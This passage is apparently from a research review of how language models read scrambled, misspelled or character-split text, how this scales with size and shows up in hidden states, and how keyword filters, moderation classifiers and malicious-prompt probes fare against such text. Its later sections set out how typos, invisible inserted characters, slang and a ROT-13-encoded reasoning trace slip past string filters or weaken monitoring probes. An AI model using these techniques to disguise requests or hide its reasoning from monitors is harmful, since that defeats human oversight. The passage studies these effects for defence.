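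None of these tests covers a model released in 2026. A researcher could easily fill this gap by taking fresh news sentences, as Cao and colleagues did, replacing a known share of the letters with digits, and reporting how much of the text each model restores. It is reasonable to expect current models to read leetspeak fluently, but no one has published a good measurement of this.

The closest substitute is *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026), a study of disguised words on social media. GPT-4o-mini correctly restored most respelled or phonetically spelled words, but only about 40% when a single code word had replaced the original. This fits the theory, because a respelling keeps part of the word while a code word leaves only the context.

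### Missing letters

Scrambled Bench and the added-space experiments both keep every letter, so neither tests how well models read text with missing letters. Stripping the vowels from the library sentence gives "Th lbrrn mvd th grdn bks t th scnd shlf." This removes 17 of its 47 letters and makes some different words identical. "Garden" and "guardian" both become "grdn", and "books", "bikes" and "beaks" all become "bks". A reader has to tell them apart using surrounding words that have also lost their vowels. A capable model would probably read this sentence correctly, but that is a prediction from the theory, not a test result.

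In *Mind Scramble*, Yu, Mao and colleagues (2024) reordered, inserted or deleted letters at different positions in words. They scored models on the same mathematics problems both for restoring the text and for answering from it. This is the right way to separate the two abilities, because the difficulty of the material stays the same. However, deleting the last letters of words is a much milder loss than cutting off a sentence. For a cut like "to the sec", a test should give separate scores for restoring "second" and for guessing the missing next word, "shelf".

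A model also has to notice when text is missing. Tong and colleagues took their missing-lines task from earlier work by Fu and colleagues, in which models scored only about 70% even on clean text, although they were nearly perfect at finding a given piece of text in a long document. An omission leaves nothing in the text to find, so a model may read the remaining lines perfectly well without realizing that others are missing.

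### Human readers

The viral claim that people can read scrambled words as long as the first and last letters stay in place overstates human ability, but GPT-4 could read such words even when those two letters moved. The weaker models of 2023 were more like people, since they did worse when the first and last letters moved.

Stollznow explains that people recognize words from familiar letter patterns, the word's outline and the context. A language model would probably restore her scrambled line from a Shakespeare sonnet at once, but it has seen the sonnet many times in training. Testing with fresh news sentences rules out success from memory.

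Models probably read fully scrambled sentences better than people do, but the published figures don't establish this. Rayner and colleagues timed people reading much milder scrambles. Cao and colleagues counted a model's remaining errors after shuffling every letter. Cao's group describes such text as often difficult for people, but tested only models. A fair comparison would need the same sentences and a time limit, because a person with a pencil and ten minutes could solve many of those anagrams.

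People have the advantage when the noise preserves the look of a character. They see a slightly odd 7 and read on, which also explains why Perea and colleagues' students read leetspeak so easily without having learned it. A model receives a different character code and has to learn the substitution from examples in its training data. A human moderator may therefore take fully shuffled words for gibberish when a model can read them, or assume that a model can read a look-alike digit when it can't.

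### Consistency

Most of these tests report averages, which can hide a model that reads a text correctly on one attempt and fails on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this unreliability in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every try and every variant in a group, the average fell to 85.8%.

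The variants in Humanity's First Exam change the wording, objects or layout of a question, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), so the exam doesn't test noisy text. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose starting questions that at least one model had got wrong. The size of the drop is therefore little guide to how models handle scrambled or misspelled text. The method would work well for noisy text, though. A test could scramble the same sentence in several ways, give the model each version several times, and count the sentences that it always restores.

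How consistently a model needs to recover noisy text depends on who is relying on it. If a harmful instruction gets past a keyword filter, the failure matters even if the model understands the instruction only once. But a developer who uses a model to clean up millions of documents before a contamination check needs it to work nearly every time. If the model restores 97% of 10,000 altered test questions, the check could still miss as many as 300.

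## Comparisons across model sizes

GPT-4 could read fully scrambled sentences in 2023 and weaker models mostly could not, but those models differed in developer, training data and design as well as size. A fairer test of scale compares models from one family, which one developer trained in much the same way at several sizes. Within a family, larger models usually score higher on noisy text. It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from being better at recovering the original text, since larger models are also better at arithmetic, following instructions and most other tasks.

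### Single words

In 2020 OpenAI tested eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on five types of word puzzle. Each type used 10,000 common English words of 5 to 14 letters, and the model had to give the original word exactly. The table shows the largest version's success rate by the number of solved examples in the prompt.

| Puzzle | "Librarian" might become | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
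|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols or spaces inserted between letters | l.i b!r/a r.i!a/n | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Scrambled except for two letters at each end | lirbairan | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters rotated | rianlibra | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Scrambled except for one letter at each end | lrabirain | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reversed | nairarbil | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With 100 examples, scores on the first four puzzles rose fairly smoothly with model size, but no version could reverse words. Reversing a word destroys no information, and a person with a pencil would find it one of the easiest of these puzzles. GPT-3's tokens averaged about 0.7 of a word, so the model had to work out the spelling inside its tokens before it could rearrange letters.

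Examples in the prompt greatly improved the results. OpenAI concluded that the model was learning the puzzles from the prompt, and found that larger models made better use of examples, so the improvement with size is partly due to better learning from them. The puzzles also leave out the surrounding sentence, which is a reader's main help with a garbled word, so the 15.1% score is weak evidence of how well GPT-3 would have read a scrambled page.

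Four years later, *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 models on rotated and fully scrambled words. The 70-billion-parameter model generally beat the 8-billion-parameter one. Both struggled with scrambled words of more than 12 letters, although the larger model kept a moderate lead. Long words are rarely ambiguous when scrambled, because few share the same letters, so the difficulty must come from how the models handle spelling.

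Chai and colleagues also altered whole exam questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks, either by shuffling letters within small groups or by inserting, deleting or replacing characters. The second method lowered scores more, as one would expect, because shuffling keeps all the letters. Its effect was clear in every model, regardless of size.

### One character at a time

When Zhuo and colleagues fed models arithmetic problems one character at a time, Qwen3-0.6B kept 41% of its accuracy and Qwen3-32B kept 97%. Most of the gain comes at the small end of the range, since they found that only extremely small models had serious trouble with this input. Qwen3-32B was only 2.6 points short of its clean score, which leaves larger models little room to improve on this test.

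*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models in the middle of the size range. It gave them questions in many languages, leaving the text unchanged but splitting it into tokens in random, unusual ways, for instance "garden" into "ga", "rd" and "en". The last column below is the clean score multiplied by the relative loss.

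| Test | Qwen3 model | Clean score | Relative loss | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4B | 44.3 | 21.1% | 9.3 |
| Arithmetic | 8B | 45.9 | 19.9% | 9.2 |
| Arithmetic | 14B | 45.3 | 16.2% | 7.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 4B | 47.6 | 14.6% | 7.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 8B | 58.1 | 12.0% | 7.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 14B | 65.3 | 10.8% | 7.1 |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that robustness improves with scale, with diminishing returns above 8 billion parameters, but their results only partly support this. In reading comprehension, every model lost about seven points, and the relative loss shrank only because the larger models started from a higher score. In arithmetic, the models scored nearly the same on clean text, so the 14B model's smaller loss is a real gain in robustness. Most of that gain came between 8B and 14B, which contradicts the claim of diminishing returns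 above 8B.

English seems to be a favourable case. On a science quiz, Qwen3-8B stayed close to its clean English score even when its tokens were nearly single characters. With single-character tokens, it lost 16% of its score on average across all 27 languages and six tests. The curve may therefore flatten at a larger model size in languages that the tokenizer and training data cover less well.

An exact search would still find everything in these two experiments, because the text itself never changed. The experiments are relevant to filters only indirectly, because altered spelling also breaks words into unfamiliar tokens. They show that larger models handle that part of the problem better.

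### Inserted characters

Zhuo and colleagues also changed the text itself, inserting one, two or three invisible, meaningless characters after every character of an arithmetic problem. They intended this to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Clean | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
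| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended reasoning | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, extended reasoning | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The comparison between the two Qwen3 models is the best evidence that scale improves recovery. With extended reasoning, they scored less than a point apart on clean problems but 45 points apart with two characters inserted, a gap that better arithmetic can't explain. The larger model has seven or eight times as many parameters, whether we count all of them or only those used for each token (about 22 billion versus 3 billion).

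The larger model's advantage depends on the amount of noise. It was 22 points with one inserted character, 45 with two and 34 with three. The gap is smaller at low noise because both models score near the ceiling on clean text. It narrows again under heavy noise because the smaller model is already near zero while the larger one's score is still falling. A researcher who tested only one noise level could therefore find a much smaller or larger effect of scale, depending on the level.

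How much of its score a model keeps also depends on the task. With one inserted character and extended reasoning, the smaller model kept 60% of its arithmetic score and the larger one 83%. On programming-contest problems, they kept 32% and 41%. Contest problems are longer and have more details to misread, and Zhuo and colleagues found that the noise hurt performance more on longer problems.

Inserting a single character after every character of a text defeats any exact keyword search. The filter then misses everything the model still understands, and in this experiment that share rises from 57.5% to 79.8% as the model grows. Normalisation can close this gap completely for a model of any size, because invisible characters have little use in ordinary English prose and an operator can delete them before searching.

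Llama 3.1 70B did far worse than Qwen3-30B despite having more than twice as many parameters. Zhuo and colleagues gave Llama its instructions in English and the other models theirs in Chinese, so the comparison isn't quite even. More importantly, 95% of Llama's answers did not include a clean version of the problem. When the researchers told it to write one out, its score rose from 10.0% to 16.2%, and a worked example raised it to 50.8%. The original score therefore largely reflected how Llama approached the task. With two inserted characters, however, Llama scored only 3.3% even with the worked example.

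### Typos

Realistic typos are much milder. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compared three sizes in each of three families, with one typo for every ten words and none in numbers. The scores below are averages over several tasks and languages, and the points lost are calculated from the scores and the relative losses.

| Model | Score with typos | Relative loss | Points lost |
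|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 12B | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 13B | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 4B | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 8B | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

Gemma's relative loss falls by almost two-thirds from the smallest model to the largest, while the number of points lost barely changes. OLMo shows the same pattern, and Qwen shows no improvement on either measure. Relative loss makes the larger models look more robust because they start from higher scores, while points lost favors the smaller ones because typos can barely lower the score of a model that is already guessing on a multiple-choice test. The real benefit of size is probably between what the two measures suggest, and it is modest at this noise level.

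One typo in every ten words breaks about three-quarters of all 13-word runs, but the largest Gemma model kept 96% of its score on such text.

The researchers repeated the test on competition mathematics with the Qwen models. Larger models were again more robust to noise, but all the models' scores fell noticeably further as the noise increased. The test had only 60 problems per language, so small differences mean little.

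Scale also helps search tools that a defender might use. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, that search for documents by meaning. Larger models generally lost less search quality when a query's surface form changed, but the benefit was weaker and less consistent when the query was reordered or paraphrased. For a developer using such a model to find altered test questions, a larger one should therefore help more with misspelled copies than with reworded ones.

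### What else changes with size

Training is the most serious alternative to size as an explanation for the improvement. OpenAI trained every version of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, 300 billion, which makes that series a cleaner comparison than most. The models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained themselves improved only slightly between 300 million and 7 billion parameters. If size alone explained most of the improvement, controlled comparisons like these should show it clearly. Only the GPT-3 comparison does, and it used puzzles that also reward learning from examples.

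Tao and colleagues provide direct evidence that training affects how well models handle noise. They measured how far noise shifted a model's predictions for the next token, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69 (completely different). With a tenth of the characters replaced, 18 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had shifts between 0.24 and 0.36. Further training on noisy text, with no added parameters, cut the average shift in a group of these models from 0.30 to 0.17, a larger change than the difference between any two of the 18 original models.

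Within one family in the same study, larger size even seemed to hurt. The shift rose from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.36 for Qwen2.5-72B, both instruction-tuned. This is real counter-evidence, but the shift may be a poor measure of recovery. A model might reasonably predict more garbled text after garbled text, which would change its predictions a lot even if it had recovered every word. When words were dropped, by contrast, larger models tended to keep more of their original predictions under heavy noise.

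Model family can also matter more than size. When Ghosh and Jyothi used unusual tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its score on average and Qwen3-8B lost 11.4%. That gap is larger than the one between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B on either test in the table above. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) studied the related problem of how training on reversed text damages small models. Qwen2.5 models became more resistant with size, while SmolLM2 models were fragile at every size.

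Even within a model family, parameter count does not reliably predict ability. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked models to translate computer programs, including some that had been run through software to make them hard to read. CodeLlama-7B succeeded on 57.1% of the clean programs and 48.9% of the altered ones, while CodeLlama-70B succeeded on 16.8% and 15.2%. The 70B model kept 90% of its clean score and the 7B model kept 86%, so the 70B model was more robust by relative loss, even though it solved less than a third as many altered programs. Its low score on clean programs probably reflects a poor fit with the prompt or the required output format more than weak coding ability.

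Extended reasoning can partly make up for a model's smaller size, but only when the noise is mild. With one inserted character, reasoning raised Qwen3-30B's score by 14 points, more than half of the 23 points gained by moving to the 235B model without reasoning. With two inserted characters, reasoning added 2 points and the larger model added 30. Comparing a small model without reasoning to a large model with reasoning will therefore exaggerate the effect of size, especially on lightly damaged text.

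The way researchers ask for an answer also affects the results. On two multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-4B's score rose by more than a quarter when Ghosh and Jyothi split the text into unusual tokens. They rightly dismiss this result, because the model often failed to follow instructions even with normal tokens. *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) used two methods to correct errors with the same Qwen2.5 models. Corrections generally improved with size under the new method, but not consistently under Zhou and colleagues' older method, which combined a model's predictions with a table of likely confusions. A study that used only the older method might have concluded that size made little difference.

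### Sudden gains and exact scores

Scoring rules can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model has the same chance of restoring each letter of a ten-letter word, independently of the others. As that chance improves, the model's chance of restoring the whole word rises much faster.

| Letters restored correctly | Ten-letter words restored perfectly |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
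| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The puzzles used to test GPT-3 had this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. On the puzzle with inserted symbols, OpenAI noticed an unusually steep rise in accuracy at the largest model size, the only one that solved most of the words. The scoring rule may explain part of that rise. OpenAI also had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell whether the improvement was abrupt or gradual. The recovery rate that Cao and colleagues used on scrambled sentences gives credit for partial repairs, so it is better suited to tracking gradual progress.

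The sudden gain is real, though, for a developer who restores damaged documents before an exact contamination check. If a model's errors are independent, raising its accuracy from 90% to 99% of words raises the share of 13-word runs it restores perfectly from about 25% to 88%.

### The missing scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models of several sizes, that predicts how a larger model will perform. Nobody appears to have published a scaling law for recovering noisy text. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* can't supply one because its comparison across model sizes mixes many kinds of alteration.

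The closest fitted formula describes the amount of noise instead of the size of the model. Tao and colleagues measured agreement between a model's predictions on clean and noisy text, and fitted this curve to each model:

agreement = A × e^(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here ε is the share of characters or words that noise altered, k is how quickly agreement falls, and A is how much agreement is eventually lost under heavy noise. When one model was left out, the average curve of the others predicted its response to character noise with an error of about 3.5%. But the formula has no term for size, and A showed no clear relation to size under character noise.

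*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) fitted lines relating robustness to model size, for models that had to continue from a chain of reasoning the researchers had altered. For every tenfold increase in parameters, robustness rose by 0.194 for a planted arithmetic error and by 0.006 for superfluous steps, on a scale where 1 is full robustness. The second figure is small because even small models coped well with superfluous steps. The study did not test damaged spelling, but the effect of size differed about thirtyfold between these two kinds of alteration, which suggests that a single law for all kinds of noise is unlikely.

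A convincing scaling law for recovery would need tests of at least five or six sizes of one model, trained on the same data, using fresh text at many noise levels. The effect of size can depend heavily on the noise level. The two large Qwen3 models that Zhuo and colleagues tested scored almost the same on clean text, but the larger one did much better when two characters were inserted. Two sizes are too few to tell whether even larger models would keep improving, and the 235B model, at 52.2% on the text with insertions, still had plenty of room to improve.

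## Experiments inside the models

Test scores show that larger models often read noisy text better, but they don't show how a network that learned mostly from whole-word tokens can read fragments at all. Researchers can study this in models whose internals are public, either by decoding the numbers a model computes before it answers or by changing those numbers and seeing what happens to the answer.

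A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 2 7B. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's state separately. The models in this section process text from left to right, so a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones.

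### Joining the pieces of a word

Models seem to combine a word's pieces at its last token. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split ordinary words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the hidden state of the last piece. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, that entry was the original whole word more than 80% of the time. When they split words by adding a typo instead, the figure was about 40%. A typo also changes the letters, so the difference roughly measures the extra harm from wrong letters.

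*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) identifies which steps in a model combine the pieces of a split word. Llama 2 rebuilds "poor" well from "po" and "or", but fails to rebuild "error" from "err" and "or". Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one attention step in the second layer from a successful run into a failed one with the same last piece. On average, this closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a complete version of the successful run's word. In pairs with the same first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found the same pattern in twelve models.

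The position of the break also matters. Llama 2 handles "ad" plus "vanced" almost like the whole word, but after "advance" plus "d" it predicts continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had started a new word like "draft".

### Decoding words from single letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the extreme case in which every character is its own token. At each layer, they compared the hidden state of every character with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five best matches. They then pooled the matches from the whole text and calculated:

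recovery score = (distinct original tokens found among the matches) / (distinct original tokens)

For example, the phrase "the garden books on the second shelf" has seven words but only six distinct ones, because "the" appears twice. If each word is normally one token and the matches at some layer include every word except "on", that layer scores 5/6, or 83%.

The table gives the ranges over four sets of multiple-choice questions, using each model's best layer for the recovery score.

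| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–97% | 81–97% | 4–8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–55% | 85–96% | 2–9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56–71% | 74–89% | 31–36 |

All three models rebuild at least half of the original tokens. But the reconstruction score poorly predicts which model is most accurate on noisy text, since Llama scores higher than Qwen and loses far more accuracy.

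Pooling the matches could inflate the score, because a common word might turn up at the wrong place in the text. Yang and colleagues checked this by counting a word only if it appeared at the position of its own letters, which lowered the scores slightly. The score may also miss words that a model has recovered. The method detected 86% of Qwen's two-letter tokens but only 39% of those with five or more letters, yet Qwen answered nearly as well as it did on normal text. Either Qwen can do without many of the longer words, or it represents them in a form that this method can't decode.

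### Testing whether the model uses the words

Decoding a word from a hidden state does not prove that the model uses that word. The model might reach the answer another way and produce the word as a by-product. To test this, Yang and colleagues removed the recovered word and checked whether the answers got worse.

Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. If h is a hidden state and w is the word's direction, written as a vector of length one, the removal is:

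new h = h − (h · w) w

The product h · w measures how far the hidden state h points in the word's direction w. Subtracting the component of h in that direction leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers subtracted it only at the word's letters, from a chosen layer through the last.

Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers, where words first become decodable, and hardly at all when it began late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were decodable in the early layers, but removing them greatly reduced accuracy. Most words were decodable in the later layers, but removing them there made little difference. Being able to decode a word from a layer therefore doesn't show that the model still needs it to answer.

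This is good evidence that the early words help cause the right answer, but a comparison with random directions would make it stronger, because disturbing a network in almost any way can lower its scores. Kaplan and colleagues ran this kind of control when they asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Cancelling the few feed-forward updates that carried the country's name cut accuracy from 88% to 41%. Cancelling the same number of random updates cut it to 74%, less than a third as large a drop.

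Yang and colleagues also tested how the models combine a word's letters. They blocked only the attention among letters of the same word. Accuracy fell greatly when they blocked it from the early layers onwards, and much less when they blocked it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers lowered the recovery scores of all three models.

The damage can be quite specific. In one example, a model that received "What is the capital of France?" one character at a time gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. Blocking attention among the letters of "France" reduced that to 18%, followed by "Rome" at 17%, "Berlin" at 12% and "Madrid" at 7%. The top answers were still capital cities, but the model had lost most of the information about which country the question named.

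These causal experiments used correctly spelled words, so they test the effect of broken tokens but not of wrong letters. They also complicate Tong and colleagues' idea that models read fully spaced text letter by letter, because a model given single letters still combines them into words.

### Spelling and context

In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) scrambled some or all of the inner letters of long words, for instance turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", and hid anywhere from none to all of the surrounding words. They measured semantic reconstruction, or how well the model restored a word's meaning, by comparing the original word's hidden state at each layer with that of the scrambled word's last token. The score is the cosine similarity of the two states, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

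The score came close to 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. Hiding the context made almost no difference, even for fully scrambled words. Wang and colleagues also found that certain attention heads, the parallel units within an attention step, focused on the scrambled word's own pieces. More heads did this when the scrambling was heavier, but they stayed in much the same places in the network. The researchers conclude that models rely mainly on word form, whereas people use context when the spelling isn't enough.

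The finding about word form is convincing, but context had little chance to help in this experiment. Every target word had at least ten letters, and scrambled words of that length are rarely ambiguous. The score also does not measure help from later words, such as "whose" after "acress", because the hidden state at the scrambled word depends only on the text up to that point. A model could still use such clues when it answers a question.

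Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, reached a different conclusion about context. They gave models definitions with typos, such as "a youneg s5wan", and asked for the word being defined, in this case "cygnet". Some of the neurons most responsive to typos were in the middle layers, which earlier research associates with wider context. The attention heads most responsive to typos spread their attention broadly. Tsuji and colleagues take this to mean that models use wider context to repair typos.

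The evidence for a dedicated repair system is weak, however. Switching off the most typo-sensitive 0.5% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B lowered accuracy from 86% to 73% on definitions with a typo and from 100% to 84% on clean ones, so those neurons matter for reading in general. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off random attention heads did more harm than switching off the typo-sensitive ones.

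### Does this explain the gains with size?

It may explain part of them. Yang and colleagues tested more models on one set of science questions, again with every character as its own token.

| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Points lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0 | 33.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8 | 3.5 |
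| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6 | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5 | 58.4 |

Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models recovered more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy. Since removing early words lowers accuracy, better early recovery is plausibly one reason the larger models do better. But the comparison covers only three models from one family and two from the other.

The pattern does not hold across model families. Llama-3.2-3B lost more than five times as many points as the similarly sized Qwen2.5-3B. Mistral-7B recovered words about as well as Qwen2.5-7B, yet its score fell to 25%, about what guessing would get on four-option questions. Evidently, a model must also be able to use the words it recovers. Yang and colleagues could not trace the differences between families to any single design feature.

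Busigin and Pinter found that the number of layers a model needs to assemble a word depends on how the model represents the order of its tokens, not on its size. Models that use a common method called rotary encoding took one to five layers, and those that learn a separate vector for each position took five to ten. The number of layers doesn't measure accuracy, so a larger model could still assemble words more accurately.

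Tsuji and colleagues compare accuracy more cleanly, because they chose definitions that each model could answer correctly without typos. With one typo, Gemma 2 scored 86% at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion. The larger models coped better with typos, but the experiments on neurons and heads do not explain why.

*Word Form Matters* reports a contrary result for heavily scrambled words. The similarity score kept rising through the layers of Llama's 1B and 3B models but declined in the later layers of the 70B model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the large model comes to treat such words as unrelated to the originals. Its later layers may instead be preparing to predict the next word, which is how Kaplan and colleagues explain a similar decline in Llama 2 7B. If so, the drop is weak evidence about whether the model understood the scrambled word.

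A direct test would be to weaken early recovery in a large model to the level of a smaller one and see whether the accuracy gap closes, but none of these studies did that. The largest model in Yang and colleagues' experiments has 9 billion parameters, and outside researchers cannot run such tests on the leading closed models. It is also unclear how far the mechanism extends to noise that adds characters. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that models filter out inserted characters internally, because the models write repaired text in whole words instead of copying it letter by letter.

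### What a defence could see

If a model rebuilds the intended word internally, a check on its hidden states or on the meaning of the text could catch text that a string match misses. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which involved a filter.

*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers could read English words behind the cipher by decoding the model's hidden states. A keyword search for those words in the written reasoning would have found none of them. This is only partial evidence that models recover plain words from disguised text, because the model was trained specifically on this cipher and the text was its own output rather than a disguised message from a user.

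David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested a defence more directly. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to recognise malicious prompts to Llama-3.1-8B. They then added typos to each message, either a few near the end (about three characters on average) or one in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages.

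| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Whole message, all tokens weighted equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |

The last-token probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts when the text was clean and 85.4% after the first kind of change. The model usually still read the request correctly, so a check on internal states can be more fragile than the model it monitors. The loss comes mostly from where the probe reads. A typo changes the hidden state sharply at the affected token, but within about ten tokens the disturbance falls below 15% of its original size. When David and colleagues added a short fixed text after the message and retrained the probe to read at the end of it, the loss shrank from 12.0 points to 0.6. Training the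 original probe on text with typos instead left a loss of 3.7 points.

These results show that hidden states can remain useful to a defender when the spelling changes. David and colleagues did not run a keyword filter on the same messages, so the results don't measure the advantage over string matching. Prompts from sources missing from the probes' training data were a larger problem than typos, reducing accuracy from over 99% to between 77% and 81% even when the text was clean.

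Probes may respond to wording rather than meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the harmful part of malicious requests with something innocent, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data similar to their training data.

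A probe that has learned alarming words would work much like a keyword list that runs after the model has corrected the spelling. It should catch many misspellings that an ordinary list misses, though none of these studies tested this. It would still raise false alarms over innocent uses of the same words.

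## Tests of keyword filters and moderation classifiers

Most filters use only the text of a message, not a model's hidden states, but they differ in how much of that text they use. A word list checks for fixed strings, while a trained classifier weighs the whole message. A large language model can also use what it learned in training about slang and odd spelling.

A filter's recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall but usually very low precision. The F1 score combines the two measures.

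### Word lists

AutoMod, the chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch, behaved much like a word list in tests, although Twitch describes it as machine learning. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent it more than 107,000 comments in channels that only they could see. At its strictest setting, it flagged 22% of the hateful ones. The researchers then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and it caught all of them.

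They also tested 50 sensitive words and phrases, and AutoMod caught all of them in their normal spelling. Its recall dropped to 4% under some of the six kinds of small alteration they tried. It still caught nearly every altered form of a few very common slurs, so a filter can cover the variants of the words that matter most.

AutoMod's reliance on particular words also caused false alarms. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless sentences, such as educational ones, that contained sensitive terms. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of them at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow some uses of this kind.

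Evidence from live chat is harder to interpret. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected 2.04 million messages from four games. Roblox had masked some of the text in about 4% of them. Most of the examples of unmasked profanity had altered spellings, abbreviations or substitute words. But any filter that catches normal spellings will leave mostly abnormal ones behind, so these examples don't show how often altered words get through. The researchers also extracted the chat from video with text-recognition software, which may have introduced some misspellings.

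### Slang and disguised spelling

Word lists miss more than altered spellings. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 620,045 posts on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo about video games, especially romance games aimed at women. They used language models to find toxic posts and the words that made them toxic. Nearly 40% of the distinct toxic words on Weibo used some variation.

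| Variation | Weibo | Reddit | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang and memes | 26.5% | 16.2% | A glossary that people keep up to date |
| Abbreviations | 6.6% | 5.1% | A table of likely expansions |
| Substituted characters | 5.0% | 0.3% | Normalisation by sound and shape |
| Emoji | 1.8% | 1.2% | A classifier that reads the context |
| Any of these | 39.9% | 22.8% | |

Correcting spelling does not help a filter catch slang, because the word is already spelled as its users intend. Someone has to learn what it means and add it to the list. Zhang and colleagues collected about 320 Chinese and 85 English toxic terms that standard lists lack. They propose a weekly update in which a language model suggests new terms and people review them. Slang made up two-thirds of the varied words on Weibo and substituted characters made up only an eighth, so correcting spelling alone would leave most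 of them unchanged.

These percentages count each distinct word once, however often people used it. Variation was more common when counted by post. The researchers' model found 24,311 toxic posts on Weibo, and 16,700 of them (69%) contained some variation. The figures for substituted characters are probably too low, since the model might also miss a heavily disguised insult. On Reddit, the researchers also kept only unbroken runs of two or more letters, which would discard many leetspeak words, so the 0.3% is poor evidence that Reddit users rarely write that way.

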